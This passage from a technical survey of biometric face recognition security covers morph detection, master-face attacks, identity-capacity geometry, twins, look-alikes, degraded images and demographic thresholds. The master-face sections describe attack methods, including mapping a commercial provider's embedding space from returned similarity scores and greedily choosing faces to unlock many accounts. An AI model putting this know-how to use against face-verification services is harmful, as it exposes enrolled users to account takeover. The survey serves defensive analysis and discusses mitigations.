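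Even this modest gain is uncertain. Both larger and smaller margins for morphs seemed to help, which is odd if margin size explains the gain. The network with equal margins was also unusually bad at ordinary verification. On the researchers' own photographs, it rejected 31.5% of genuine pairs at an FMR of 1 in 1,000, while the other six networks rejected between 12.0% and 18.7%. Medvedev and Gonçalves report one result per setting, so their baseline may have been an unlucky training run. When they instead adapted a network they had already trained without morphs, the match rate at 1% honest rejections fell for three kinds of morph and rose for the other three.

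All these networks are also weak by current standards. They rejected about 10% of genuine LFW pairs at an FMR of 1 in 1,000, whereas the networks in *Breaking High Confidence* rejected 0.4% at 1 in 100,000. The method might work better or worse on a stronger network.

### Blending the photograph again

Jin and colleagues leave the recognition network alone and add a separate check at the gate. They blend the document photograph with the traveller's live photograph and measure how much closer the blend is to the live photograph than the document was:

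Δs = cos(live, blend) − cos(live, document)

They reason that if the document photograph is genuine, blending it with the live photograph combines two pictures of the same person, so the similarity hardly changes. A morph is only partly the traveller's face, so blending in the live photograph increases the traveller's share and the similarity rises.

The midpoint formula raises a difficulty here. Suppose the new blend lands exactly halfway between the document and the live photograph, and write s for the cosine between those two. Then

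Δs = √((1 + s)/2) − s

For a midpoint morph with s = 0.71, the shift is 0.22. But an honest traveller whose old passport photograph also scores 0.71 gets the same shift. Under this assumption, Δs depends only on s and falls steadily as s rises, so it ranks pairs just as plain similarity does and can't detect anything new. Δs can improve on similarity only if real blends deviate from the midpoint, and do so differently for honest documents than for morphs.

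The experiments suggest that they sometimes do. Jin and colleagues tried three blending methods. The table gives the error rate, averaged over four networks, at the threshold where the share of unmorphed photos flagged equals the share of morphs missed.

| Score | FRLL-Morphs, both users | FEI Morph, criminal | FEI Morph, accomplice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain similarity | 0.43% | 1.7% | 15% |
| Δs, landmark blend | 0.10% | 1.2% | 12% |
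| Δs, diffusion model | 0.70% | 1.1% | 11% |
| Δs, StyleGAN | 6.8% | 4.5% | 24% |

Landmark blending beat plain similarity in every test, while the diffusion model beat it only on FEI Morph. StyleGAN did worse than plain similarity, perhaps because its images look less like the people they are meant to show. The best results on FRLL-Morphs are less precise than they look, because the set has only 102 genuine comparisons, so one wrongly flagged traveller would add about one percentage point to the error rate.

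The method looks useful for catching criminals. On FEI Morph, catching 99% of them meant flagging 3.7% of honest travellers when the morphs were made by landmark blending, and about 2% when they were made with the diffusion model. But catching 99% of accomplices meant flagging more than half of the honest documents.

Accomplices are harder to detect because many FEI morphs give the criminal a weight of only 0.3, so the document photo is already close to the accomplice's real face. Di Domenico and colleagues found that four earlier detectors also got worse as the document photo and the live face became more similar. This is a serious weakness at the passport office, where the person at the counter is the accomplice. Their own detector, ACIdA, therefore compares embeddings and also looks for visible traces of blending. Those traces may be missing or different in an image that a decoder produces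 from scratch.

### How many morphs detectors catch

Independent tests on hidden data give lower figures than the best laboratory results. In May 2026, Ngan told a workshop that one of the leading detectors in NIST's evaluation would catch roughly 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging one unaltered photograph in 100. This detector, like the one by Jin and colleagues, compares the document with a second photograph. NIST's *FATE MORPH* uses a stricter limit of 3 false alarms in 1,000 in its summary table.

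Whether 72% is good enough depends on how rare morphs are. Suppose 10 in every million travellers carry one. The detector would catch about seven of them and flag around 10,000 honest people, too many to pull aside for an interview. Biometric Update reports that Ngan suggested running detectors in the background for now and investigating the flagged cases afterwards. She also hoped that developing algorithms that can tell twins apart would solve much of the morph problem.

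Ngan and Grother report that detectors examining only the document photograph work well on morphs from software they were trained on, but often very poorly on morphs from other software. Detectors that compare two photographs are more consistent because they rely mostly on identity rather than on the traces a particular program leaves.

A passport office can also look for morphs by searching its old passport photographs, using software that many agencies already own. A morph lies at a moderate distance from each of its two contributors, so the search may return both of them, with scores that are high but lower than a genuine photograph would get. In 2022, NIST tested this with one earlier photograph of each person in the database. At one false alarm in 100 searches, the best method caught 92% of morphs when both contributors were in the database and 77% when only the applicant was.

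A middling score does not prove that the photograph is a morph. Ngan and Grother warn that ageing, injury, surgery and poor photographs also lower genuine scores, and they recommend that investigators take a new high-quality picture of the traveller and compare again. If the score stays far below the normal range and the passport is much less than ten years old, a morph becomes more likely.

Keeping morphs out of passports is considered one of the most effective defences. If a trusted attendant takes the photograph in person and sends it straight to the passport agency, the applicant cannot choose the picture. Some applicants have to travel a long way for this, but agencies can shorten the trip by certifying photographers at town halls and post offices.

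## One face that matches many enrolled people

A forger makes a morph for two particular people. A master face is an image made to match as many different people as possible, so that someone can try it on a stranger's account without knowing what the stranger looks like. If a service has enrolled n people with templates t₁ to tₙ, the coverage of an image x is the share of them that it matches:

C(x) = (number of templates with cos(f(x), tᵢ) ≥ τ) / n

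The false match rate (FMR) is the average of C(x), the share of enrolled users that image x matches, over ordinary photographs of other people. At an FMR of 1 in 1,000, a stranger's photograph matches 0.1% of users on average. A master face is an image found by searching for the maximum of C(x). Since 2021, researchers have disagreed about how far a single image's C(x) can exceed the average.

### Searching for the maximum

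The idea of a master face, one that matches many enrolled people, came from fingerprints. Phones with small sensors compare only part of a finger, and some partial prints match many users. Nguyen, Yamagishi and colleagues applied the idea to faces in 2020. Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf independently built a similar search, and master faces became well known through the numbers they reported in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (2021).

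Coverage has no useful gradient, because it changes only by whole people and most tiny changes to a face don't affect it. Both groups therefore used evolutionary search. StyleGAN turns a list of 512 numbers into a realistic face. The search tries a batch of these lists, counts how many people each face matches, and draws the next batch from around the best ones. Shmelkin and colleagues added a small network that predicts which lists are promising, so only 22 of every 1,000 had to go through the slow steps of generating and matching a face.

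They used one photograph of each of the 5,749 people in LFW. For single faces, they ran the search on 4,038 of these people and tested the result on the other 1,711. For sets of nine, they chose each new face to match people whom the earlier faces had missed.

| Network | Best randomly generated face, new people | Best searched face, new people | Nine searched faces, same people |
|---|---|---|---|
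| Dlib | 4.73% | 21.56% | 63.92% |
| FaceNet | 9.94% | 16.60% | 43.82% |
| SphereFace | 6.78% | 17.60% | 44.15% |

The claim that one face can match over 20% of people is based on results from Dlib, an older 128-dimensional network. Shmelkin and colleagues used the threshold Dlib's developer recommends and did not report an FMR for it. FaceNet and SphereFace had thresholds meant for an FMR of about 1 in 1,000, so their best faces matched about 170 times as many people as an average photograph should. The figures for nine faces are less impressive than they look because the search and the test used the same people.

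On FaceNet, the best of many randomly generated faces had a coverage of almost 10%, so coverage varied widely from face to face even without optimisation.

Many of the master faces looked old. Shmelkin and colleagues suggest that the faces of white men over 60, a common group in LFW, vary less than those of younger white men, so one older face can match a larger part of its group.

### The same images on newer networks

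In *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022), Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues ran the images that both groups had published through six newer networks, including ArcFace and MagFace. They used three datasets of 13,000 to 26,000 photographs each. At an FMR of 1 in 1,000, the master faces matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people on average. The master faces' similarity scores were distributed much like those of ordinary strangers.

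The 0.31% can't be right as printed. On the same dataset, the same network matched only 0.19% of people at the looser FMR of 1 in 100, and loosening a threshold can't reduce the number of matches. All six networks show this reversal on that dataset, so perhaps two columns got mixed up. On the other two datasets, the highest value is 0.20%. Even that is hardly above chance, because a person counted as matched if any of their photographs matched, and many people had several.

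Both groups had used large parts of LFW to make their master faces, but the faces did no better on LFW than on the other datasets. The earlier results therefore depended on the network, not on testing the faces against the same people used to make them. Terhörst and colleagues conclude that a master face works only on the network it was made for.

Terhörst and colleagues' experiment shows that faces fitted to old networks fail on new ones. Shmelkin and colleagues had never claimed otherwise. Terhörst and colleagues didn't fit any faces to a new network, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when someone does.

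### Faces fitted to the service's own network

Many companies pay a provider such as Amazon or Tencent for each face comparison instead of running their own recognition network. Anyone can become a customer of the same provider. In *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, published at the security conference CCS, Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied what an attacker could learn by doing so. They assumed that the attacker gets between 5 and 30 attempts at an account and sees only "accept" or "reject".

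The provider never reveals its embeddings, but it does return similarity scores for pairs of photographs. Put the unknown embeddings into the columns of a matrix A. The table of their cosine similarities is then

S = AᵀA

Any other matrix L with LᵀL = S is a rotated or mirrored copy of A. A customer can therefore reconstruct how the faces are arranged around the sphere without knowing which way the sphere is turned. The arrangement is enough to determine coverage, because rotating or mirroring all the vectors together changes no angle between them.

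Choosing the few points that together match the most people is then a standard problem called maximum coverage. Finding the best answer is impractical, but a greedy rule (repeatedly take the point that matches the most people not yet matched) always reaches at least 63% of the best coverage possible with the candidate points. Paik and colleagues applied the greedy rule to photographs of 93,431 people, turned the chosen points into faces with an earlier method from the same laboratory, and tested the faces on other datasets.

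They report a success rate up to 9.5 times that of someone who submits random photographs. The next table converts the multiples into probabilities of getting into one account, for target photographs from LFW. ElasticFace, an open network, stood in for a provider's network.

| System | Attempts | FMR | Random photographs | Master faces | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticFace | 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.008% (1 in 12,500) | 0.076% (1 in 1,300) | 9.5 |
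| ElasticFace | 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.054% (1 in 1,900) | 0.441% (1 in 230) | 8.2 |
| ElasticFace | 30 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.09% (1 in 32) | 12.13% (1 in 8) | 3.9 |
| Amazon | 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.007% (1 in 14,000) | 0.046% (1 in 2,200) | 6.6 |
| Amazon | 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.049% (1 in 2,000) | 0.143% (1 in 700) | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 30 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.294% (1 in 340) | 0.817% (1 in 120) | 2.8 |
| Amazon | 30 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.92% (1 in 34) | 5.22% (1 in 19) | 1.8 |

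The multiple of 9.5 is for ElasticFace, and the highest multiple for Amazon's service is 6.6. Both are based on very few matches. Other LFW rates in the paper differ in steps of about 0.013%, which implies roughly 7,700 target photographs, so 0.076% is about six of them. LFW has only 5,749 people, so some of the six may show the same person. The multiples at looser thresholds are smaller but far more reliable.

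The risk to a single account is low. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, the loosest that US government guidance allows, 30 attempts with master faces against one account on Amazon's service would have less than a 1% chance of success. The risk grows with the number of accounts an attacker can try. An attacker who made five attempts with master faces at each of 10,000 accounts would get into about 14 of them, compared with 5 using ordinary faces.

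It also grows when a system searches everyone at once, as a door that admits any employee does. If each enrolled person has an independent probability ρ of matching at least one of the submitted faces, the probability of at least one match among N people is

1 − (1 − ρ)ᴺ

With 1,000 employees and an FMR of 1 in 100,000, Amazon's 0.046% becomes 37%, compared with 7% for random photographs.

The experiment used looser thresholds than Amazon's default, so these numbers seem to overstate the risk for a company that keeps the default. The three FMRs correspond to confidence scores of about 23, 45 and 69, while the default threshold is 80. Paik and colleagues also compared image files directly and didn't attack any deployed service, so their results don't show that a master face would get past a camera and a liveness check.

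As a control, they also tested master faces made on a different network. With 30 attempts at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, these faces matched 1.18% of targets on ElasticFace, compared with 0.33% for random photographs and 1.69% for master faces fitted to the target network. On Amazon's service they matched 0.47%, again between the other two. So Terhörst and colleagues were right that fitting to the target network matters, but their finding that master faces do about as well as ordinary strangers doesn't always hold for faces made on a modern network. With only five attempts against Amazon on LFW, though, the faces made on a different network did slightly worse than random photographs.

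The faces look like white men, yet they matched photographs of women and of people who aren't white. Paik and colleagues think the faces look this way because the step that turns points into pictures draws on a photograph collection dominated by white men. Nobody asked human observers to judge these faces, but even by a classifier or a casual glance, a match between a woman and a picture of an unfamiliar man clearly conflicts with perceptual identity.

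The attack depends on knowing whose network the target service uses. This is often public, because providers advertise their customers and data protection rules can oblige a service to name the companies that handle face data. Paik and colleagues call for more caution about such disclosures. Hiding the provider would probably give little protection, because mapping Amazon's network cost about $100 and an attacker could map several providers. It would also prevent users from finding out who processes their faces. Adding noise to the scores that customers receive would hinder the mapping more directly. Allowing fewer attempts helps regardless of what the attacker knows. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, lowering the limit from 30 attempts to five cuts the success rate on Amazon's service from 0.82% to 0.14%.

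### Accuracy that stays put while coverage moves

A test of ordinary pairs may miss this. In *Pairwise Accuracy Is Not Security*, a 2026 technical report that has not been peer reviewed, Nazari searched for nine high-coverage embeddings on each of six networks, with full access to the weights and again with one photograph of each person in LFW. Nazari repeated the search with two face detectors, which crop and align the face differently, and two ways of rounding the threshold.

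| Network | MTCNN, strict rounding | RetinaFace, loose rounding | RetinaFace, strict rounding | Accuracy (MTCNN / RetinaFace) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosFace | 47.2% | 24.6% | 0.23% | 99.65% / 99.58% |
| ArcFace | 45.7% | 21.4% | 0.45% | 95.47% / 99.55% |
| AdaFace (vision transformer) | 6.6% | 28.8% | 2.4% | 99.90% / 99.70% |
| FaceNet (CASIA) | 37.3% | 58.1% | 41.4% | 98.97% / 97.97% |

For CosFace, coverage ranged from 0.23% to 47.2% while accuracy stayed near 99.6%. Nazari concludes that accuracy can't be used to judge this kind of weakness, and blames two seemingly minor choices, rounding and alignment. The two should be considered separately because the evidence for one is much better than for the other.

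The first issue is rounding. Nazari wanted an FMR of 0.001, but the standard LFW test has 3,000 different-person pairs in ten folds, with 300 per fold. The measured rate in a fold must therefore be a multiple of 1/300, so it can't be 0.001. Nazari doesn't state the number of pairs, but the reported rates of 0 for the strict threshold and about 0.003 for the loose one fit 0/300 and 1/300. In effect, one or two unusually similar pairs in each fold set the threshold.

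Even this doesn't explain why the two thresholds are so far apart. The measured rate jumps from 0 to 1/300 at the most similar pair, so thresholds just either side of the jump should be almost identical, but Nazari's differ by 5% to 11%. The looser threshold must lie well past the jump, perhaps just before the rate rises again at the second most similar pair.

CosFace's strict threshold is a distance of 1.132 (a cosine of 0.36), and its loose one is 1.262 (a cosine of 0.20). Paik and colleagues used a larger sample, more than four billion pairs, to set thresholds for four open networks. An FMR of 1 in 1,000 corresponded to cosines between 0.18 and 0.23, and 1 in 100,000 to cosines between 0.29 and 0.34. If CosFace resembles these networks, its loose threshold gives an FMR close to the intended 1 in 1,000, and its strict one gives an FMR below 1 in 100,000. The choice Nazari describes as rounding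 would then change the FMR more than a hundredfold, so it makes sense that coverage changes about as much.

The accuracy in the table couldn't have shown the change anyway, because Nazari lists a single value for both thresholds. For FaceNet that value is 97.97%, but the reported error rates imply an accuracy of 94.0% at the strict threshold and 96.6% at the loose one, so the 97.97% must come from some other threshold.

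The evidence for the alignment result is stronger. With strict rounding in both cases, switching CosFace from RetinaFace to a version of MTCNN that leaves a wide margin around the face raised coverage from 0.23% to 47.2%, and accuracy rose slightly too. Nazari also turned the embeddings into pictures, and nine pictures still covered 45.7%. The effect was weak for the vision transformer and slightly reversed for FaceNet, and ArcFace's accuracy fell by four points. Nazari doesn't know why the switch has this effect on CosFace.

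With RetinaFace, the pictures kept between 32% and 55% of the embeddings' coverage. For one version of AdaFace at the loose threshold, nine pictures covered 7.2% of LFW. This is in line with Paik and colleagues, whose ten pictures for ElasticFace matched 4.7% of LFW targets at an FMR of 1 in 1,000, without using LFW in the search. On well-aligned photographs, a handful of fitted pictures seems to match several times as many people on a modern network as random ones would, though this is still far below the 44% of 2021.

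### How many people can share one matching point

In a second test, Nazari picked a few people at random from LFW and searched for one embedding that matched all of them. For two, three or four people, the search succeeded nearly every time, on every network, even with the strictest settings. In one demonstration, a slightly altered photograph of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton matched all four Beatles. Nazari argues that if a network separated identities well, no embedding could match more than one person, and calls the result an "irreducible floor" that only better models can remove.

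None of these papers makes the following calculation, which suggests otherwise. Suppose N people have embeddings v₁ to v_N that are all at right angles to each other, as separate as unrelated directions usually are. Add them up and scale the sum to length one:

m = (v₁ + … + v_N) / ‖v₁ + … + v_N‖

The squared length of the sum is N, because all the cross terms are zero. So the cosine between m and each person is

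m · vᵢ = 1/√N

At a threshold of 0.36, m matches all N people as long as 1/√N is at least 0.36. This holds for up to seven people, since 1/√7 is 0.378 and 1/√8 is 0.354. No other point can match more, because the squares of its cosines with N perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. At a threshold of 0.20, the limit is 25 people.

Success with two to four people is therefore what ordinary, well-separated embeddings would produce. FaceNet is a partial exception. At its strict threshold, a cosine of 0.54, one face can match three people whose embeddings are perpendicular, but not four, so the four-person result requires embeddings that are slightly closer together than perpendicular.

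Nazari's standard is that the acceptance regions of different people shouldn't overlap at all. With a threshold of 69 degrees, no network can meet it for more than two people. Two regions that extend 69 degrees from their centres stay apart only if the centres are more than 138 degrees apart, and three directions can't all be more than 120 degrees apart, in any number of dimensions. A better model would help only by letting the service use a tighter threshold.

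The same arithmetic casts doubt on the lowest coverage in Nazari's table. For CosFace, nine points matched 13 of 5,749 people, or 0.23%. But if any four people share a matching point, nine points can match 36 people, and if each point matched seven people, they could match 63, or 1.1%. The search evidently missed much better points. It starts near the average of several hundred people, where a point may match nobody, and while the count stays at zero, it gives little indication of which direction to search. The real range for CosFace is probably closer to fortyfold than to two-hundredfold.

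Seven people per point still can't explain 47.2%. For that, embeddings must crowd together. If every pair among the N people has a cosine of s instead of 0, the cosine between their mean and each of them becomes

m · vᵢ = √( (1 + (N − 1)s) / N )

which for two people is the midpoint formula for morphs. As N grows, this approaches √s instead of zero. A group of any size can match a single point if s is at least τ², and at a threshold of 0.36 that is only 0.13. Terhörst and colleagues object to the early work that people who cluster around one point would already match each other. At a cosine of 0.13 they don't come close.

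Crowding of this kind can also leave accuracy exactly where it was. Suppose that some flaw, such as an unfamiliar margin around every face, gives all embeddings a common component of size c in a direction m:

vᵢ = c·m + √(1 − c²)·wᵢ

where wᵢ is the person's embedding without the flaw, at a right angle to m. The cosine between two photographs changes from wᵢ · wⱼ to

vᵢ · vⱼ = c² + (1 − c²)(wᵢ · wⱼ)

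The same rule raises every score and narrows the gaps between scores, so the order of the pairs stays the same. Once engineers adjust the threshold, the system makes the same decision on every pair as before, so the FMR and false non-match rate (FNMR) don't change. But the point m now has a cosine of c with everybody. If the old threshold was 0.20 and c is 0.25, the new threshold is also 0.25, so m matches the entire population.

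Real flaws won't be this simple, and nobody has checked whether this happened to CosFace. Checking would be easy, because c is roughly the length of the average of many people's embeddings.

Nazari proposes that developers report, alongside accuracy, both coverage and the largest number of random people one embedding can match. The second figure would add little beyond the threshold, since it should be at least about 1/τ². Coverage is more useful if it is tested on people not used in the search, with an FMR measured on enough pairs. Even then, low coverage may only mean that the search was weak.

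### How many identities fit on the sphere

Terhörst and colleagues also tried to find a theoretical limit on the share of people any master face could match. They define the capacity of a face space as the largest number of embeddings that fit on the sphere with no two of them matching. They then work out how many of those embeddings one master face could match at once, and take that number divided by the capacity as the limit.

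Both numbers are hard to compute, so they solved the problem for 3 to 10 dimensions and fitted curves. For d dimensions and a distance threshold r, their capacity curve is

N = exp( d(0.993 − 0.436r) + 3.701 − 3.706r )

With 512 dimensions and the threshold of 1.132, it gives about 10¹¹¹ identities. Their other curve, which grows only with the cube of d, gives about 5.5 million identities that one master face can match, which is practically zero as a fraction of the total. They conclude that master faces will disappear as networks learn to separate people better.

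They warn that the extrapolation indicates only rough magnitudes, but it is less accurate than that. In 24 dimensions with a distance of 1, mathematicians know that the exact capacity is 196,560, but the curve gives about 636,000. The error should be much larger in 512 dimensions.

A packing argument used in *On the Capacity of Distinguishable Synthetic Identity Generation under Face Verification* (Razeghi, 2026) gives safer limits. If the sphere has no room for another person, every point on it lies within 69 degrees of someone, so the 69-degree caps around these people cover the sphere. Each cap covers about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ of it, so there must be at least 5 × 10¹⁶ people. Caps of half that radius can't overlap, which limits the number to about 10¹²⁸. Even at the lower limit, the sphere has room for far more than eight billion people.

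The packing argument also works for people who all match one point, if their feature vectors lie in a ring 69 degrees from it. At least 1.7 billion people fit in that ring without matching each other, so the cubic curve's figure of 5.5 million is far too low. Perfect separation alone therefore wouldn't rule out a face that matches a fifth of humanity.

A master face matches fewer people when their feature vectors are spread evenly over the sphere. People can fail to match each other and still be clustered in a small part of it. Terhörst and colleagues compute a ratio that compares a master face with a sphere packed full of identities, but real users are few and occupy a small part of the sphere, and a master face needs to match only them. Their conclusion about the future holds if better networks distribute people evenly, and the fitted faces of 2026 suggest that current networks don't yet.

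Capacity shrinks further once each person has more than one photograph. Razeghi treats a person's photographs as a cap of radius ρ around a centre. To guarantee that no photograph of one person matches any photograph of another, the two centres must be at least

arccos(τ) + 2ρ

apart. With the 69-degree threshold, a radius of just over 10.5 degrees pushes this past a right angle, and then at most 513 people fit in 512 dimensions. At 26 degrees, only two do. Ordinary verification works anyway because the photographs of two people rarely vary in exactly the directions that bring them together. An attacker can look for those directions on purpose.

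Razeghi tested synthetic people from DigiFace-1M, a collection of computer-rendered faces with 72 views of each. For each person, at least 95% of the image pairs had to match, and for any two people, at least 95% of the image pairs between them had to fail, a much weaker requirement than a guarantee. Razeghi set each network's threshold using 50 other synthetic people, at an FMR of 1 in 1,000.

| Network | People tested | Matched themselves reliably | Largest group also distinct from each other |
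|---|---|---|---|
| TFace | 200 | 70 | 58 |
| Network trained on synthetic faces | 200 | 9 | 9 |
| SFace | 200 | 2 | 2 |

Most people dropped out because the network didn't match their images across views, and few because it confused them with someone else. Razeghi points out that the numbers describe this sample and don't estimate the networks' capacity. When the radii covered 95% of each person's images, none of the 19,900 pairs of people met the stricter geometric condition.

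The number of dimensions also mattered. When Razeghi projected TFace's embeddings from 512 to 128 dimensions and set a new threshold, the largest group fell from 58 people to 12. With 32 dimensions, it fell to zero.

Razeghi also tried thresholds set on LFW to let through 0.1% of different-person pairs. On the synthetic faces, which no one had designed to match each other, these thresholds let through 7.33% of such pairs with SFace, 2.55% with the network trained on synthetic faces and 9.06% with TFace.

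## False matches without an attacker: twins, look-alikes, blurred images and demographic groups

Ordinary photographs of different people can match by accident, like the synthetic faces in Razeghi's test. These false matches are most common with twins and look-alikes, with images too poor in quality to show who is in them, and with strangers of the same sex, age and origin.

### Twins

Phillips, Flynn and colleagues (2011), in *Distinguishing Identical Twins by Face Recognition*, tested identical twins in a controlled study and broke down the results by lighting, expression, sex and age. According to Ramachandra, Venkatesh and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Face Morphing Attacks*, the study covered three recognition systems. Scores for a pair of twins were closer to scores for two photographs of one person than to scores for two strangers.

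*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2022) reports NIST's tests of more recent algorithms on 698 pairs of twins. Most pairs had posed for good portraits at the Twins Days festival, and the rest came from US immigration records. The threshold gave a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000 on mugshots of same-sex strangers. The table shows the share of festival twins that five accurate algorithms matched as the same person.

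| Algorithm | Identical twins | Fraternal, same sex | Fraternal, different sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenseTime 006 | 99.6% | 81.2% | 2.9% |
| SenseTime 005 | 99.6% | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Paravision 010 | 99.5% | 78.3% | 4.4% |
| PSL 009 | 99.5% | 84.8% | 16.2% |
| Idemia 008 | 99.6% | 78.3% | 5.9% |

The few identical twins that the algorithms told apart had differently shaped faces or wore hats. The five values in the right-hand column are rough because they appear to come from a sample of only 68 comparisons, where two false matches amount to 2.9%.

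Fraternal twins share about half their genes, as other siblings do, so two brothers or two sisters who aren't twins probably also match far more often than strangers. Their age difference should make them slightly easier to tell apart than fraternal twins.

The festival pictures of each pair of twins were taken on the same day, which may have raised the scores. But twins also scored above the threshold in the immigration photographs, which are of lower quality and vary more. Scores fell with age in both collections, but not far enough to drop below the threshold.

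Hanaoka and colleagues found that as algorithms became more accurate on mugshots, they did not get better at distinguishing same-sex twins. A handful of algorithms did separate identical twins, but they also failed to match photographs of the same twin. Identical twins score about as high as two mugshots of one person, so a threshold high enough to reject them would also reject too many genuine users.

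Twins barely affect a system's FMR. *Face Recognition*, a NIST presentation (Grother, 2026), lists twins among the exceptions to the technology's accuracy and gives their share of the US population as 0.7% for identical twins and 2.4% for fraternal twins. About 58% of fraternal pairs are of the same sex. At the acceptance rates in the table, roughly 1.8% of Americans have a twin whom the system would accept in their place. But a stranger drawn at random from 330 million people is almost never the user's twin, so twins add only about 1 in 18 billion to the FMR. Apple claims an FMR of about 1 in a million for Face ID and warns separately that a false match is more likely for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

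Skin texture might distinguish twins. Hanaoka and colleagues point to an algorithm patented in 2004 that could do this from pores and other fine patterns, given at least 120 pixels between the eyes. Many current networks shrink the image first. A crop 112 pixels wide can't have 120 pixels between the eyes, so a network that uses such crops can't learn to use this detail.

### Unrelated look-alikes

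Ramachandra and colleagues compared 16 pairs of look-alikes with 16 pairs of identical twins. A professional photographer took the look-alikes' pictures in even light, without heavy make-up. The study tested ArcFace and a commercial system, with thresholds set for an FMR of 1 in 1,000. The commercial system's scores for twins overlapped heavily with its scores for genuine pairs. ArcFace was better at separating both twins and look-alikes from genuine pairs, but 16 pairs of each kind are too few to rank the systems.

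The researchers mainly studied morphs and give no match rate for the unaltered photographs, but the morph results show indirectly how similar the look-alikes are. On the commercial system, 93% of unevenly blended morphs of look-alikes matched both people, compared with 2% for ordinary pairs.

The look-alikes came from a 2022 study by Joshi and colleagues, *Look-alike humans identified by facial recognition algorithms show genetic similarities*. Judging by its title, algorithms helped choose them, so high scores are expected. To measure how often a network confuses people who look alike, researchers would need human observers to choose the pairs.

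When the network falsely matches twins, or look-alikes close enough to fool an observer, it makes a mistake that a border guard could also make. The two images have similar embeddings and appear to show the same person, but they show different people. An algorithm that reliably separated identical twins would have to use details that most people overlook.

### One cluster for every kind of spoiled image

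In *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition* (2021, final version 2023), Deng, Xiong and colleagues found that when photographs of many different people are blurred beyond recognition, their embeddings gather in one place.

The researchers took 10,000 faces from a training set and degraded 1,000 of them with blur, low resolution, rotation, distortion or a covered area. When they grouped the embeddings by distance, one cluster was more than a hundred times larger than any other. Naturally poor images from WIDERFace, a face-detection dataset, also formed a single cluster, although the images didn't look alike. The centre of the cluster of artificially degraded images had a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the centre of a cluster of naturally poor images from another dataset.

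The training set contained mostly recognisable faces, and the loss had no term that would pull unrecognisable ones together. Deng and colleagues suspect that the cluster forms because face recognition depends on very fine distinctions, since they saw the same clustering in networks that recognise clothes or people's whole bodies. By contrast, networks for everyday objects tend to group blurred pictures separately from dark ones.

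Let m be the average embedding of the cluster, scaled to length one. The recognisability score of an embedding v is

e = 1 − v·m

A picture scores 0 if its feature vector points to the middle of the cluster and 1 if the vector is at a right angle to that direction. Clear faces typically scored above 0.95, and pictures below 0.6 were hard for people to recognise too.

Blur can make strangers match each other and stop a user from matching her own clear template. Both effects follow from the formula in the discussion of master faces, v = c·m + √(1 − c²)·w, where c is the picture's cosine similarity to the centre of the cluster, m, and w carries the identity. Suppose two strangers' pictures are both poor, with c = 0.7, and their w parts are at a right angle. Their similarity is 0.7² = 0.49, so they match at a threshold of 0.36. Now suppose two clear photographs of one user score 0.50, and blurring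 one of them raises its c from 0 to 0.7. The score falls to √0.51 × 0.50, or 0.357, and the system rejects her. Real blur also damages w, which lowers her score further.

Deng and colleagues let the system return "unsure" when either picture scored below 0.60, and counted each "unsure" as a non-match. They tested this on single images from IJB-C, a difficult collection of celebrity photographs and video frames. The table gives the false non-match rate (FNMR).

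| FMR | No quality check | SER-FIQ, an earlier quality measure | Recognisability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 69.8% | 40.3% | 38.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 45.4% | 20.2% | 18.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17.5% | 11.6% | 11.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.1% | 7.2% | 6.7% |

At an FMR of 1 in 100,000, the check reduces false rejections by 58%, even though it turns away some genuine users itself. Without it, spoiled pictures of strangers produce many of the highest false scores, and the threshold has to be high enough to exclude them. Removing these pictures allows a lower threshold, which admits more genuine pairs than the check turns away. SER-FIQ, which rates a picture by how stable its embedding is, gets most of the same benefit, so the gain comes mainly from setting bad pictures aside and less from this particular way of finding them.

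In another test, on sets of several pictures per person, the researchers subtracted the c·m part from every embedding and scaled the result back to length one. The FNMR at 1 in 100,000 fell from 11.4% to 6.4%, almost as far as when they gave the clearer pictures more weight.

### Vector length as a sign of quality

The recognisability score uses the direction of an embedding. The vector's length before scaling can also indicate image quality, since poor pictures tend to produce short vectors, and AdaFace uses this length in training. MagFace (2021) trains the network to make the length informative. Its loss rewards longer vectors but also requires a larger margin from them. A clear photograph whose vector already lies near its own person's direction can meet that margin, so its vector grows, while a blurred photograph's vector stays short because it can't.

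A toy model suggests how length and direction might be connected. Suppose the unscaled output is a fixed vector b of length 1 plus a signal from the face at a right angle to b. If a clear face gives a signal of length 10, the output's length is about 10 and its cosine similarity to b is only 0.10. If blur cuts the signal to length 1, the output's length is 1.4 and its cosine similarity to b is 0.71. Anything else that weakens the signal also shortens the vector and turns it towards b. Deng and colleagues regard the two effects as unrelated because their embeddings all have length one, but that doesn't rule out a common cause before the scaling step.

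The choice between the two measures can depend on what a service stores. If it stores only scaled templates, it no longer has the original vector length, but it can still compute the recognisability score.

### Checking pictures before the comparison

NIST has also found that poor pictures affect current algorithms. Grother shows an example in which a face of 32 by 24 pixels receives a high similarity score when compared with a picture of someone else. False matches and false non-matches both increase when heads turn sideways. He describes a "capture envelope" of conditions under which face recognition should work, one of which is that the head is turned no more than about 5 degrees to either side. He advises keeping anomalous pictures out of the network.

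A service can check a picture's quality as soon as the camera takes it and ask for another if it is too poor. This matters most at enrolment, because a poor selfie at login affects only that login, while a template near the centre of the cluster stays on file and can match many strangers' poor pictures. A face detector alone won't prevent this, because a picture can be clear enough for it to find a face but too poor to show whose face it is.

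### One threshold for everyone

Good pictures of ordinary strangers can also match, and these false matches are much more common in some groups than in others. NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnic origin because many of its photographs come with no more direct information. For its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), NIST chose 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

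Grother gives newer results for an Innovatrics algorithm, using one global threshold set for a nominal false match rate of 1 in 33,000. The table covers pairs of men aged 20 to 35 born in the same country.

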